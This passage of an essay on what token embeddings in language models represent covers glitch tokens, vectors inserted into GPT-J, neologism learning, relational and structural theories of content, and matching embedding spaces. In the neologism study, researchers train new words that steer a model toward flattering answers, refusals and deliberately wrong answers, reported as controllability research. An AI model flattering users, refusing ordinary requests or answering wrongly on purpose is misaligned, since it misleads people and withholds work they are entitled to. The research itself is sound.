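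The problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Tang, Qi and colleagues also tested every token in the vocabularies of several open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. At least one test failed for 22,026 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B (17% of the vocabulary) and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B (12%). These figures probably overstate the number of under-trained tokens, because models often have trouble spelling even common words and counting their letters.

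In one of their examples, a user asks about *fort awesome*, with a space, and the model correctly describes a library of icons. Without the space, *fortawesome* is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues repair such cases without changing the model. Their program replaces the glitch token's ID with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same string, so the network receives several well-trained vectors instead of one bad one. In ten models, this fixed an average of 85% of the glitch tokens. The researchers chose each replacement by testing candidates on the model, but measured the result with different prompts.

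The repair shows that the network can usually handle the string when it is represented by other vectors. But splitting a normal word into different tokens can make the model fail. Byte-pair encoding forms the glitch token *rastructure* as a step in building *Infrastructure*, so deleting the merge rule for *rastructure* leaves *Infrastructure* in three pieces. The model then fails a test that it passed when the word had its own vector. Deleting the rules for all the glitch tokens fixed 37% of them in Llama but broke almost 10% of the normal tokens. The single vector for *Infrastructure* evidently gives the network something that it doesn't reliably construct from the parts.

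Glitch tokens fail because the network has rarely received their vectors as input during training, not because the vectors hold no meaning. The vectors in Bochkov's random-pixel model held no meaning either, but the network received each one whenever its token occurred in the training text, and so could learn to use it. The vector for *SolidGoldMagikarp* is unique and identifies its token perfectly, but a network that has hardly ever processed it has learned no response to it. Repairs can therefore change either the embeddings or the network. Tang and colleagues mention one earlier method that edits the embeddings of glitch tokens, and another that leaves the embeddings alone and attaches a small trained addition to the network.

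### Definitions of vectors that belong to no word

The network also responds to vectors that it did not encounter in training. To study these responses, Watkins inserted new vectors into GPT-J's embedding table and had the model complete the sentence "A typical definition of … is", with the inserted vector in place of the dots. GPT-J's own embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, and nearly all of these embeddings lie at a distance of about 1 from their average.

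The first experiments changed the embeddings of real words. A linear probe could identify the first letter of a token from its embedding with 98% success, so the embeddings contain a direction for each initial letter. Subtracting enough of the H direction from *hatred* makes GPT-J answer that the word does not begin with H. Watkins tested whether GPT-J could still define the word. Subtracting 1 unit removes the H component exactly, and subtracting 2 reverses it. Up to 10 units, the definition remained "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility", with small additions. At 20 it became circular, "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something", and at 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

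A moderate change to the vector for *hatred* along one direction altered the model's judgement about spelling but not its definition of the word, so the two depend on partly separate features of the vector. The definition also survived moderate changes in random directions. This shows that vectors in a region around the original have much the same effect as the original, but not that the model reads definitions from a particular direction.

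Further away, the definitions varied with distance from the average of all the embeddings. That average, which belongs to no word, was defined as "a person who is not a member of a group". Random points about as far from it as real tokens are were mostly defined as persons who belong to groups, along with power, states of being and the ability to do something. The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, where they included small round holes and yellowish-white pieces of metal. Beyond about 500, they were again mostly about members of groups. GPT-3 gave similar definitions for several glitch tokens, such as "a person who is not a Jew" for *davidjl*.

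Watkins wondered whether this was some primitive scheme of categories, but offered no explanation. A more mundane explanation may be that the model has to produce a definition, and if the vector gives it little information, it falls back on phrases that begin many dictionary entries. Changing the prompt supports this. When the prompt began with "According to the dictionary", 90% of the definitions for points very close to the average were "to be" or "to become", and persons and groups disappeared. If the definitions reflected the content of these vectors, rewording the prompt should not change them from noun definitions to verb definitions.

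GPT-J produced definitions for random points as readily as for *hatred*, so a fluent definition is not evidence that a vector means anything. A researcher who had tried only one prompt might have mistaken the results for a discovery about the model's concepts.

### A new word and the model's account of it

More recent work also checks the answers to such questions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding a new token to a trained model and training only that token's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They added a request for "a [new token] answer" to ordinary questions and paired each question with a particular kind of answer, such as a flattering one or a single sentence. They started the new embedding as a copy of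 an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of *accurate*, and used gradient descent to adjust it until the model was likely to give such answers.

On 100 new questions, the new words usually worked almost as well as the training examples. Hewitt and colleagues then prompted the model to define the words. Although it had never been given a description of them, its definition of the word for wrong answers included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

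The model's description might be made up, as GPT-J's were for random points. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and checked whether it changed the answers in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Answers the word should produce | New word | Model's description | First synonym given | Best synonym given |
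|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Most descriptions passed the test, so the model was not simply inventing them. The exception was the description of the word that fills answers with "like", which largely missed how the word changed the model's behaviour. Single synonyms did much worse, which is unsurprising where the target has no one-word name.

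A description can pass the test without being a correct translation. In an earlier trial, the model offered *lack* as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. This is not a plausible definition, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such cases machine-only synonyms. The description of the word for wrong answers has a similar fault, since an answer can be complete, coherent and still wrong. Plug-in evaluation shows that two expressions have similar effects on the behaviour the researchers chose to measure. Expressions with different meanings can have similar effects, so the test does not show which of them, if any, gives the content of the vector.

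The model also needs to get its description from the vector, not the surrounding text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem for methods in which a language model describes its own or another model's internal vectors. On some tasks, the descriptions contained nothing that the describing model couldn't have worked out from the original text. This objection applies less to a new word, because the model can't guess its meaning from its spelling or past use. The prompt does reveal that the word describes a kind of answer, but the model gave quite different descriptions for flattery and refusal when only the vector had changed and the prompt was the same.

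### Vector, network or both

Bochkov fixed the vectors and trained the network. Hewitt and colleagues did nearly the reverse, fixing the network and training one vector. Both largely succeeded, so training can put the information about a word in either part, depending on which is free to change. In an ordinary model both are trained, and the information ends up divided between them in proportions that none of these experiments measures.

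A vector's effect depends on the network that receives it. A rotated copy of a model needs rotated embeddings, so the unrotated vector for flattery would probably do nothing in particular in a rotated copy of Gemma. Glitch tokens are an example of this dependence without any rotation, since the network never learned to respond to their vectors.

A token's vector can be the vehicle of any content the token has, even if that content depends on the network around it. A fuel gauge's needle would indicate nothing without the dial and the wiring, but when the needle moves from half to a quarter, only its position changes what the gauge indicates. Similarly, shifting the vector for *winter* changed Gemma's answers while its other weights stayed the same. Content that depends on something else can also be fully determinate, as the meaning of a signal flag is once the fleet has agreed on a code.

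The experiments leave open which content that would be. The researchers measured the shift's effect through the model's choice of words, so the shift, like a readout, doesn't show whether the vector now represents winters as kinder or *winter* as a word that goes with *kind*.

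## Whether relations between vectors single out what each one stands for

Shifting the vector for *winter* or decoding facts from it doesn't show what it stands for, but it may be a mistake to ask about one vector at a time. The vectors in an embedding table might get their contents from their places among the others. On an unlabelled map of European cities, no dot by itself stands for Prague, but anyone who knows the distances between the cities can work out which dot must be Prague. Similarly, if only one assignment of contents fits the whole pattern of vectors, the contents could be determinate even though nobody can interpret the numbers.

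### Positions, roles and correspondences

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a view of this kind, state-space semantics, for brains and neural networks. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Each face is a point, and each dimension is a feature that affects how similar faces look, such as the width of the nose, so faces that look alike lie close together. By 1998 Churchland had stopped tying content to the dimensions. In a passage quoted in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003), he did not treat position as enough to fix a point's content, which depended on its position relative to the other points with content and also on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

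Conceptual-role theories explain a concept's meaning by what a thinker does with it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this idea to language models. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass or sell them only online, so no physical feature makes something a stamp. Roughly, a stamp is whatever people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of *stamp* therefore depends on *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*, and a model that connects these words in the right way has acquired part of that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, since *justice* and *perpetual motion machine* are meaningful without anything to point to.

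Distances in an embedding table could be at most a small part of a token's conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill write that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. A row of the table doesn't combine with anything until the layers above process it, so the conceptual role belongs to the row and the network together.

According to theories of structural correspondence, content depends on a match between relations inside a system and relations among things outside it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the places. The two relations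 can differ in kind, as joint activity and nearness in space do, as long as their patterns agree. Williams also describes a study by Abdou and colleagues in which the vectors that three language models computed for colour words had a modest but statistically significant match with a standard map of how similar the colours look.

A conceptual role can lie entirely inside a system, while a structural correspondence requires something for the system's states to correspond to. Theories of content based on either one must address whether the pattern of relations picks out a single set of contents.

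### What the dimensions mean

Fodor and Lepore objected that a space of meanings explains nothing until someone explains its dimensions. If one dimension of a space of faces is the owner's weight rather than the width of the nose, faces that look alike no longer lie close together. One could also define *apple* by its place in a space of colours, or *red* by its place in a space of fruits, and the geometry doesn't show which is right.

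The dimensions also need contents of their own. If the "redness" dimension gets its content from its position in a further space, the dimensions of that space need explaining in turn, and so on without end. Churchland replied that dimensions get their content from causal relations to the world. But if red things can give "redness" its content, Fodor and Lepore ask, why can't dogs give *dog* its content directly? Positions in the space would then not be needed to explain content.

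Part of this objection doesn't apply to embedding tables. A rotation can replace all of a table's columns without changing the model, so a relational theory can ignore the columns and use only the distances or angles between vectors, as Churchland did in 1998.

The same problem arises for distances. Fodor and Lepore stress that things are always similar in some respect, and the distance between two embeddings doesn't specify which. *Cats* resembles *cat* in what it is about, *dogs* in being plural, and *cars* in spelling. A single distance combines all these respects. People have to decide which relations in the world to use before they can check whether the distances match them.

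Fodor and Lepore also deny that similarity of content could replace sameness of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of a comatose Nixon. A theory on which the vector for *Monday* stands for anything similar to Monday would have the same problem, because Tuesday is similar to Monday, but a meeting on Tuesday is not a meeting on Monday. A relational theory can instead hold that a vector's exact position gives it an exact content, and that nearby vectors have different but similar contents, just as two dots close together on a map can stand for different towns.

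### How networks of different sizes could share contents

If content depends on position in a space, it is unclear how two thinkers with different spaces could share content. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person's concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Their spaces have different dimensions, and the geometry provides no way to compare positions between them. Language models literally have this problem, since GPT-J's embeddings have more than five times as many dimensions as RoBERTa-base's.

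Churchland replied with an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell, which Shea describes in detail. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in one of four numerical codes, with between 1 and 96 input units, and had between 1 and 10 units in a hidden layer. After training, Laakso and Cottrell presented all the samples again and recorded the activity of the hidden units, which gave one point per sample. They then

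- calculated the distance between every two points in a network, 196,251 distances in all;
- ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest apart;
- compared the rankings of different networks, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The ranking doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so it can be used to compare spaces of different dimensions. All the networks with at least three hidden units arranged the colours in much the same way. The input codes were not similar in this way, so the similarity came from training.

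Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The axes of the measured space are units of the network, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness, so a measure of similar activity is not yet a measure of similar content. They added that agreement in part of a semantic space can hide large differences elsewhere. If two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are alive, they probably don't share a concept of rock.

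Shea thinks this reply still wrongly assumes that every extra unit adds a dimension of meaning. On Shea's account, the vehicles of content are clusters of points, and networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters. That explains how the colour networks could share contents, but it means that relations no longer constitute content. The distances determine which states count as the same vehicle, while a cluster's content comes from whatever property of the samples matters to the network's correct output. Two networks could therefore arrange their clusters differently and still represent the same colours.

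The experiment also compared only networks trained on the same samples, and the researchers matched points across networks by the colour sample that produced them. They tested whether matched points were arranged the same way in each network, but did not test whether the matching could be worked out from the arrangement alone.

Relational content may also be too unstable for two speakers to share. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, learning one new word could change the meaning of every word a speaker knows. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) distinguish changes in the vectors' absolute positions from changes in their relative distances, and argue that only the latter could threaten communication. They built two small language models and observed both kinds of change as the training text grew.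 A word's stability was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently it was used in the text.

Common words could therefore have fairly stable contents on a relational theory. Rare words would be a problem, because their distances from other words still partly reflect the random values their vectors started with, and this randomness would become part of what they mean.

### When an arrangement allows only one labelling

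Suppose we know only the distances between points within each of two spaces, and have no paired samples or dictionary to show which point in one corresponds to which in the other. Whether the distances are enough to match the points depends on the symmetries of the arrangement.

Suppose *cat*, *dog*, *wolf* and *lion* are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so that moving right goes from cats to dogs and moving up goes from pets to wild animals. If the labels are removed, there are 24 ways to put them back. Eight of these give the correct distance between every two words, corresponding to the square's four rotations (including no rotation) and four reflections. For example, if *cat* is exchanged with *dog* and *lion* with *wolf*, words on the same side are still 1 apart and words at opposite corners are still 1.41 apart, so the distances don't show that the labels are wrong.

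A fifth word can remove all this freedom. Put *tiger* at (0.2, 0.9), close to *lion*.

| Word | Position | Distances to the other four words, shortest first |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | 0.92, 1, 1, 1.41 |
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1.20, 1.41 |
| wolf | (1, 1) | 0.81, 1, 1, 1.41 |
| lion | (0, 1) | 0.22, 1, 1, 1.41 |
| tiger | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22, 0.81, 0.92, 1.20 |

Every word now has a different list of distances, so only one of the 120 possible labellings fits. This depends on where the fifth word is. If it were at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), all eight labellings of the corners would still fit. If it were at (0.5, 0.9), two would fit, because the left and right halves would still be mirror images.

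Real embedding spaces match only approximately, so near-symmetries also matter. If *tiger* were at (0.48, 0.9), its distances to *lion* and *wolf* would be 0.49 and 0.53. Only one labelling would fit exactly, but small differences between two languages or two training runs could make the mirror-image labelling fit better.

Conceptual roles can be symmetrical too. Suppose an operation on two symbols, A and B, gives A when both inputs are A, and gives B otherwise. The operation is "and" if A means true and B means false, but "or" if those meanings are swapped. Adding a "not" that exchanges A and B doesn't help, because it works the same way on both interpretations. Choosing between them requires a fact from outside this system, such as that its user asserts the sentences that come out as A. So the role of "and" in combining truth values isn't enough to give it a determinate meaning, though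 its role in a whole language may be.

### Matching word spaces without a dictionary

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words and are much less regular than a square. Several research groups have tried to match one vocabulary to another using only the arrangement of their vectors. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) survey this work in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*.

The best-known early method comes from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, which Lample, Conneau and colleagues released in 2017. It starts with separately trained word vectors for two languages, such as English and Italian, without a list of translations. One program adjusts a mapping from the English space to the Italian one, while another is trained to distinguish the mapped English vectors from the real Italian ones. Once the second program can no longer do this reliably, the two sets of vectors roughly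 coincide. The method then generates its own dictionary and uses it to refine the mapping by Procrustes analysis, which finds the transformation that brings the paired vectors closest together.

Some words are moderately close to many others and so turn up as false translations. Lample and colleagues adjusted the similarity scores to compensate for these "hubs". For common language pairs, including English and Spanish, the resulting translations were as good as or better than those of methods that used a dictionary.

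Training two programs against each other is fragile and tends to fail when the languages are very different. In 2018, Artetxe and colleagues found a more reliable starting point. They listed each word's similarities to the other words in its own language, sorted by size, much like the lists in the table above, and compared these lists across languages. After repeated refinement, this also worked for English and Finnish. Ramidi and Scharp report that it performed about as well as lightly supervised systems, and occasionally better.

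A 2025 method by Jha and colleagues, vec2vec, translates one model's vectors into another's. It needs no paired examples and no access to the model that produced the original vectors. At best, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the vectors the target model would produce. They also retained enough information for the researchers to infer facts about the original texts and partly reconstruct them. But these vectors represent whole texts, and specialised models produce them after processing all the words, so the result doesn't show that one can match two models' tables of token embeddings. Cosine similarity also measures how close a translation comes to its target, not how often the target is the nearest candidate.

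Matching across different kinds of data is possible but less reliable. Schnaus and colleagues matched models of images with models of language using no paired examples. Ten categories can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all, and the best-fitting matching was correct for up to 100% of the categories. An image classifier built with a more scalable version of the method was right 51.1% of the time on a standard ten-category test, where guessing gives 10%. Chung and colleagues also did better than chance when they matched vectors for spoken and written words, but much worse than a system trained on paired examples.

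As in the square, extra points help to rule out wrong matchings. Aho and colleagues simulated a learner that must pair two new words with two new pictures by comparing how similar each one is to concepts it already knows. Its accuracy was about 80% with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. This learner started with some correct pairs, unlike the methods that match whole spaces without any.

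These results are good evidence that the arrangement of a large vocabulary's vectors often leaves few plausible ways to match its words to those of another vocabulary used in similar ways. They are weaker evidence about token fragments and rare words, which dictionary tests mostly leave out. A high average score also doesn't mean that every word has a unique match.

### Why independently trained spaces match

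Ramidi and Scharp use "representational alignment hypothesis" for the claim that such spaces share an underlying structure. They distinguish it from the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), the claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with an idealised argument. Suppose every event produces exactly one observation in each medium, such as a picture or a description, and different events produce different observations. Then two events occur together as often as their pictures or their descriptions do. Training that captures these frequencies, as word2vec's does, would therefore produce the same geometry from any medium, up to a rotation.

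The assumption fails for much of what people write and draw. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English and Portuguese words for dragons occupy almost identical places in their respective spaces, near the words for serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons to observe. Words such as *the* and *if* don't stand for things in the world. Ramidi and Scharp therefore propose the more modest explanation that people experience things in certain combinations and produce texts and pictures that reflect these combinations. Someone who describes a hiking trip is likely to use *mountain*, *trail* and *camping* together.

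Some of the agreement between models may arise because they often share training methods, which can impose a particular geometry whatever the data are. Common measures of agreement can also give high scores to spaces with quite different overall shapes. Even real agreement may reflect human interests, since people choose what to write about and design cameras around what human eyes can see. Ramidi and Scharp also cite one set of theoretical results predicting that small changes, such as adding a penalty on large weights, would weaken or destroy the agreement.

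The dragon example also shows that two spaces can match perfectly without either referring to anything. Someone can translate *dragon* correctly from the arrangement of vectors alone, even though there are no dragons for the vectors to be about.

### The same arrangement in two subjects

A pattern of relations can more easily determine what vectors stand for if only one subject has that pattern. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found that language models arrange quite different subjects in similar ways. For each concept, they averaged a model's internal vectors over texts that express the concept and subtracted the average over texts that don't, so the vectors they studied were not token embeddings.

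One comparison was between 18 expressions for states of water, such as *icy water* and *boiling water*, and temperatures in degrees Celsius. Cowley and colleagues worked with the differences between vectors, which they call moves:

m(x → y) = v(y) − v(x)

One study paired water expressions with temperatures, so that the vector difference between *icy water* and *boiling water* corresponds to the one between 1 °C and 100 °C. It measured the angle between every two differences among the water expressions, did the same for the temperatures, and checked whether the two sets of angles had a similar order. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.62. Random pairings averaged 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint tend to be similar under any pairing, but fewer than one in a thousand random pairings reached 0.62. The water expressions and the temperatures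 are therefore arranged similarly, but they don't share a "warmer" direction, since corresponding differences were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07.

Words for war were also arranged like words for argument, with *attack* corresponding to *criticise* and *surrender* to *concede*, even though the war vectors came from texts that described only literal fighting. Words for size and importance were similarly arranged, as were words for food and ideas, though the last result depended partly on a single weak pair. Two models with 32 billion parameters gave consistent results. The method was less successful with professions. Doctors, patients and clinics should correspond to lawyers, clients and law firms, but only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect that other similarities between professions hide the pattern.

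The shared patterns would make it hard to identify a concept from a small region of the space. If the arrangement of a group of vectors fits war, it also fits argument fairly well. Relations to the rest of the vocabulary can still distinguish the two, just as *tiger* distinguished the corners of the square. Cowley and colleagues specified the correct pairing in advance and compared it with random ones, so they didn't test whether someone could find the correct pairing from the arrangement. They also say that their results don't show that the models use these relations.

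### From another space to the world

Matching an English embedding space to an Italian one can show that two vectors have corresponding roles, but it shows what either vector refers to only if someone already knows what the other refers to. Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar point with the story of an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can write fluently about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and couldn't pick one out.

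Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could learn what the messages are about. It could arrange its pictures in one space, match that space to the space of words, and so connect *coconut* with pictures of coconuts. The octopus would be using relations to do this, but it would also need the camera to link the words to the world. Without the camera, it would have only a pattern that could match many things.

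In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. That view amounts to saying that there are some relations with a certain pattern, and Newman objected that any collection of the right size has relations with that pattern. For example, we can match *cat*, *dog*, *wolf*, *lion* and *tiger* with Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter, and define the "separation" of two planets as the distance between their two words. Mars and Jupiter then have a separation of 0.22, and the five vectors correspond perfectly to the five planets. Adding *tiger* to the square left one possible labelling only because the table had already specified the words and the distances between them.

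Counting only real relations, such as how similar two animals look or how closely related they are, would exclude separation as artificial. This would rule out the planets, unless some real relation among them happens to have the same pattern. The distances between vectors still wouldn't determine which real relation they correspond to, so the problem Fodor and Lepore raised about dimensions would arise again.

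W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even complete knowledge of how people use words would not settle what the words refer to. If speakers of an unknown language say *gavagai* whenever a rabbit is present, the word might refer to rabbits, but also to attached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, since all three are always present together. A linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same *gavagai*. But the expression translated as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", so the answer "yes" would fit rabbit parts as well. A linguist can always keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others. Quine later called this the inscrutability of reference.

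Hilary Putnam gave the argument a general form in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Any rearrangement of the things in the world can give each thing exactly one counterpart. We can then reinterpret every name to refer to the counterpart of what it used to refer to, and every predicate to be true of the counterparts of the things it used to be true of. If Felix the cat and Rex the dog are each other's counterparts, *Felix* now refers to Rex, and *sleeps* is true of the counterparts of sleeping things. "Felix sleeps" then means that Rex is the counterpart of something that sleeps, which is true exactly when Felix sleeps. The same holds for every other sentence, so the pattern of truths and inferences stays the same while nearly every word changes its reference. In Putnam's example, *cat* refers to cherries and *mat* to trees, and "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible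 situation.

Putnam's rearrangement changes only what an interpreter takes the vectors to stand for. Unlike the rotation of an embedding table, it leaves all the vectors and weights as they were, so no measurement of the model's internals or outputs could detect it.

Suppose the vector for *cat* stands for dogs and the vector for *dog* stands for cats. If *tiger* is also in the vocabulary, this swap seems to give the wrong distances, because tigers resemble cats more than dogs. But the interpreter can restore the match by saying that distance stands for permuted similarity, the similarity between animals after cats and dogs have changed places. A large and irregular vocabulary therefore rules out a swap only if distance already stands for ordinary similarity.

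Piantadosi and Hill could accept much of this, since they don't think meaning requires reference. On their view, a word could have a determinate role without a determinate referent. But they also claim that the right relations between concepts allow one to determine what the concepts refer to. The permutation arguments are a serious obstacle to that claim unless the relations include some to things outside the system.

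### Correspondences that a system exploits

Defenders of structural correspondence usually concede that correspondences are too common to give anything content by themselves, so they count only those that a system exploits. Williams breaks this requirement into two parts, each of which excludes a kind of accidental match.

Relations between a system's vehicles can represent something only if the system's processing is sensitive to those relations. In an example that Williams takes from Shea, the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they don't represent the pattern.

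The match must also help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its states, their match with the asteroids doesn't help to explain why the frog succeeds in catching flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the sensitivity requirement. Williams describes a study in which Merullo and colleagues gave models questions about capital cities. In certain layers, a model added a particular vector to its internal state, which changed its provisional answer from *Poland* to *Warsaw*. Adding the same vector in other contexts moved *China* towards *Beijing* and *Somalia* towards *Mogadishu*. It often raised the capital in the ranking of possible answers without bringing it to the top, and in 37% of cases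 it had no effect. The study shows that adding a vector affects the answer, but it does not show that the model compares *France* with *Paris* and applies the difference to *Poland*, which Williams offers only as a speculative extension.

It is harder to test what explains a model's success, because two correspondences may each explain it. The vectors for countries and capitals could match the political facts, or they could match patterns in how people use the names. A model that relies only on the patterns of use will still usually get the capitals right, since people mostly write them correctly, and its match with the political facts would then be a side effect.

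Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal vectors in two separate ways, one that makes them fit countries' true capitals better and one that makes them fit the most common pairings of country and city in text better. These pairings probably differ for some countries, since writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. If fitting the true capitals better improves the model's performance more, the model uses a correspondence with the political facts.

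What counts as better performance depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people knew, "Warsaw" would be a false answer but still the most likely next word. Williams argues that "Warsaw" should count as a success for a model trained only to predict text, while a model trained further on people's judgements of its answers may have the task of getting the facts right. This makes content depend on the purpose of training, which is a topic for functional theories of representation.

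An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to the proposed test. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal vectors of two language models, then pushed the vectors away from the positions that fitted the real coordinates. The models became much worse at naming a city's country. Pushing the vectors towards the right positions helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had learned only to predict text, so the fair measure would have been how likely their answers were as continuations, rather than whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't try the rival adjustment, which would push the vectors towards patterns in how city names are used. This matters because the coordinates may come from word associations, as Barenholtz argued, and pushing the vectors may have disrupted those associations too.

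These experiments all changed vectors inside the network rather than rows of the embedding table. The study that shifted the vector for *winter* did change rows, but it didn't test whether a match with actual winters makes the model more successful.

The exploitation requirement gives a good reason to exclude asteroids and planets, since they play no part in explaining why a model answers questions about animals correctly. Permuted similarity is harder to exclude because it is defined in terms of ordinary similarity. Any adjustment that improves the match with one improves the match with the other by the same amount, so no experiment can separate them. A defender of the requirement has to argue that ordinary similarity gives the better explanation, since permuted similarity is relevant only through its definition in terms of ordinary similarity.

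That is a reasonable argument against the cherries-on-trees interpretation, but it doesn't help decide whether the vector for *cat* stands for cats or for the use of the word *cat*. Patterns of use are not artificial, and a model's training text supplies them directly. To show that the vector stands for the animal, one would need cases like Sydney and Canberra, in which the facts about cats differ from what people usually write about them, and a model that does better by following the facts.

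## When information in a vector counts as representing something

A match between vectors and the world gives the vectors content only if it helps explain why the system that uses them succeeds. Most philosophers similarly hold that carrying information is not enough for representation. A token's vector carries a lot of information, but so do smoke and tree rings, and hardly anyone thinks smoke represents fire in the way the sentence "there is a fire" does.

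### Information without error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes two kinds of meaning with a case of measles. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, and they could not mean this if she didn't have it. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she is ill. Philosophers call the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. They usually count the contents of thoughts as non-natural because thoughts can be false, whereas something with only natural meaning, such as smoke from a fire, cannot be.

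Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In one of their cases, a person puts on glasses whose prisms flip the image, and reaches to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its states still depend on the object's position as reliably as before, so they carry just as much information about it.

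If the rows for *cat* and *dog* swap places in a trained model's embedding table, every row still identifies its token and the amount of Shannon information stays the same. But the model will presumably treat cats as dogs, an error that measuring the information would not reveal.

Information also doesn't determine a single content. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a light patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three. Green leaves would also represent past sunlight, because they carry information about it.

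Large systems contain many accidental correlations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of spurious correlations between a model's internal states and outside properties grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, much of the reported agreement between models disappeared, though some agreement in local structure remained.

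### What the row for *cat* guarantees

Fred Dretske nevertheless tried to build content out of information, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal r carries the information that something is F if

P(it is F | r, k) = 1 and P(it is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make the fact certain, and the fact must not have been certain before.

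When a model fetches row 5847, the probability that the token *cat* has occurred rises from perhaps one in 50,000 to 1, so the row carries the information that its token occurred. It doesn't carry the information that the text is about a cat, because *cat* can also refer to a jazz musician or to a Unix command that prints files. If nine in ten occurrences are about the animal, the row raises the probability of that to only 0.9, short of the 1 that Dretske requires.

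A weaker standard would count anything the row makes more likely. The row would then carry information about cats, but also about mice, fur and visits to the vet, which come up more often in texts that contain *cat*.

Under Dretske's strict standard, a signal carries the information that something is F only when it is F, so it can never carry false information. To allow for error, Dretske added a learning period. While an animal learns, a teacher makes sure that a certain internal state occurs only when there is a dog, and the state acquires the function of responding to dogs. When a fox later triggers the state, it still has the content *dog*, so it misrepresents the fox as a dog.

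### Dogs, foxes and the string "cat"

Jerry Fodor argued that this doesn't explain why the state means *dog*. Suppose a fox seen in bad light would also have triggered the state during the learning period, had one appeared. Then the state could equally well mean *dog or fox*, and the animal makes no error when a fox triggers it. To solve this disjunction problem, a causal theory needs a principled reason to count some causes of a state as part of its content and exclude the rest.

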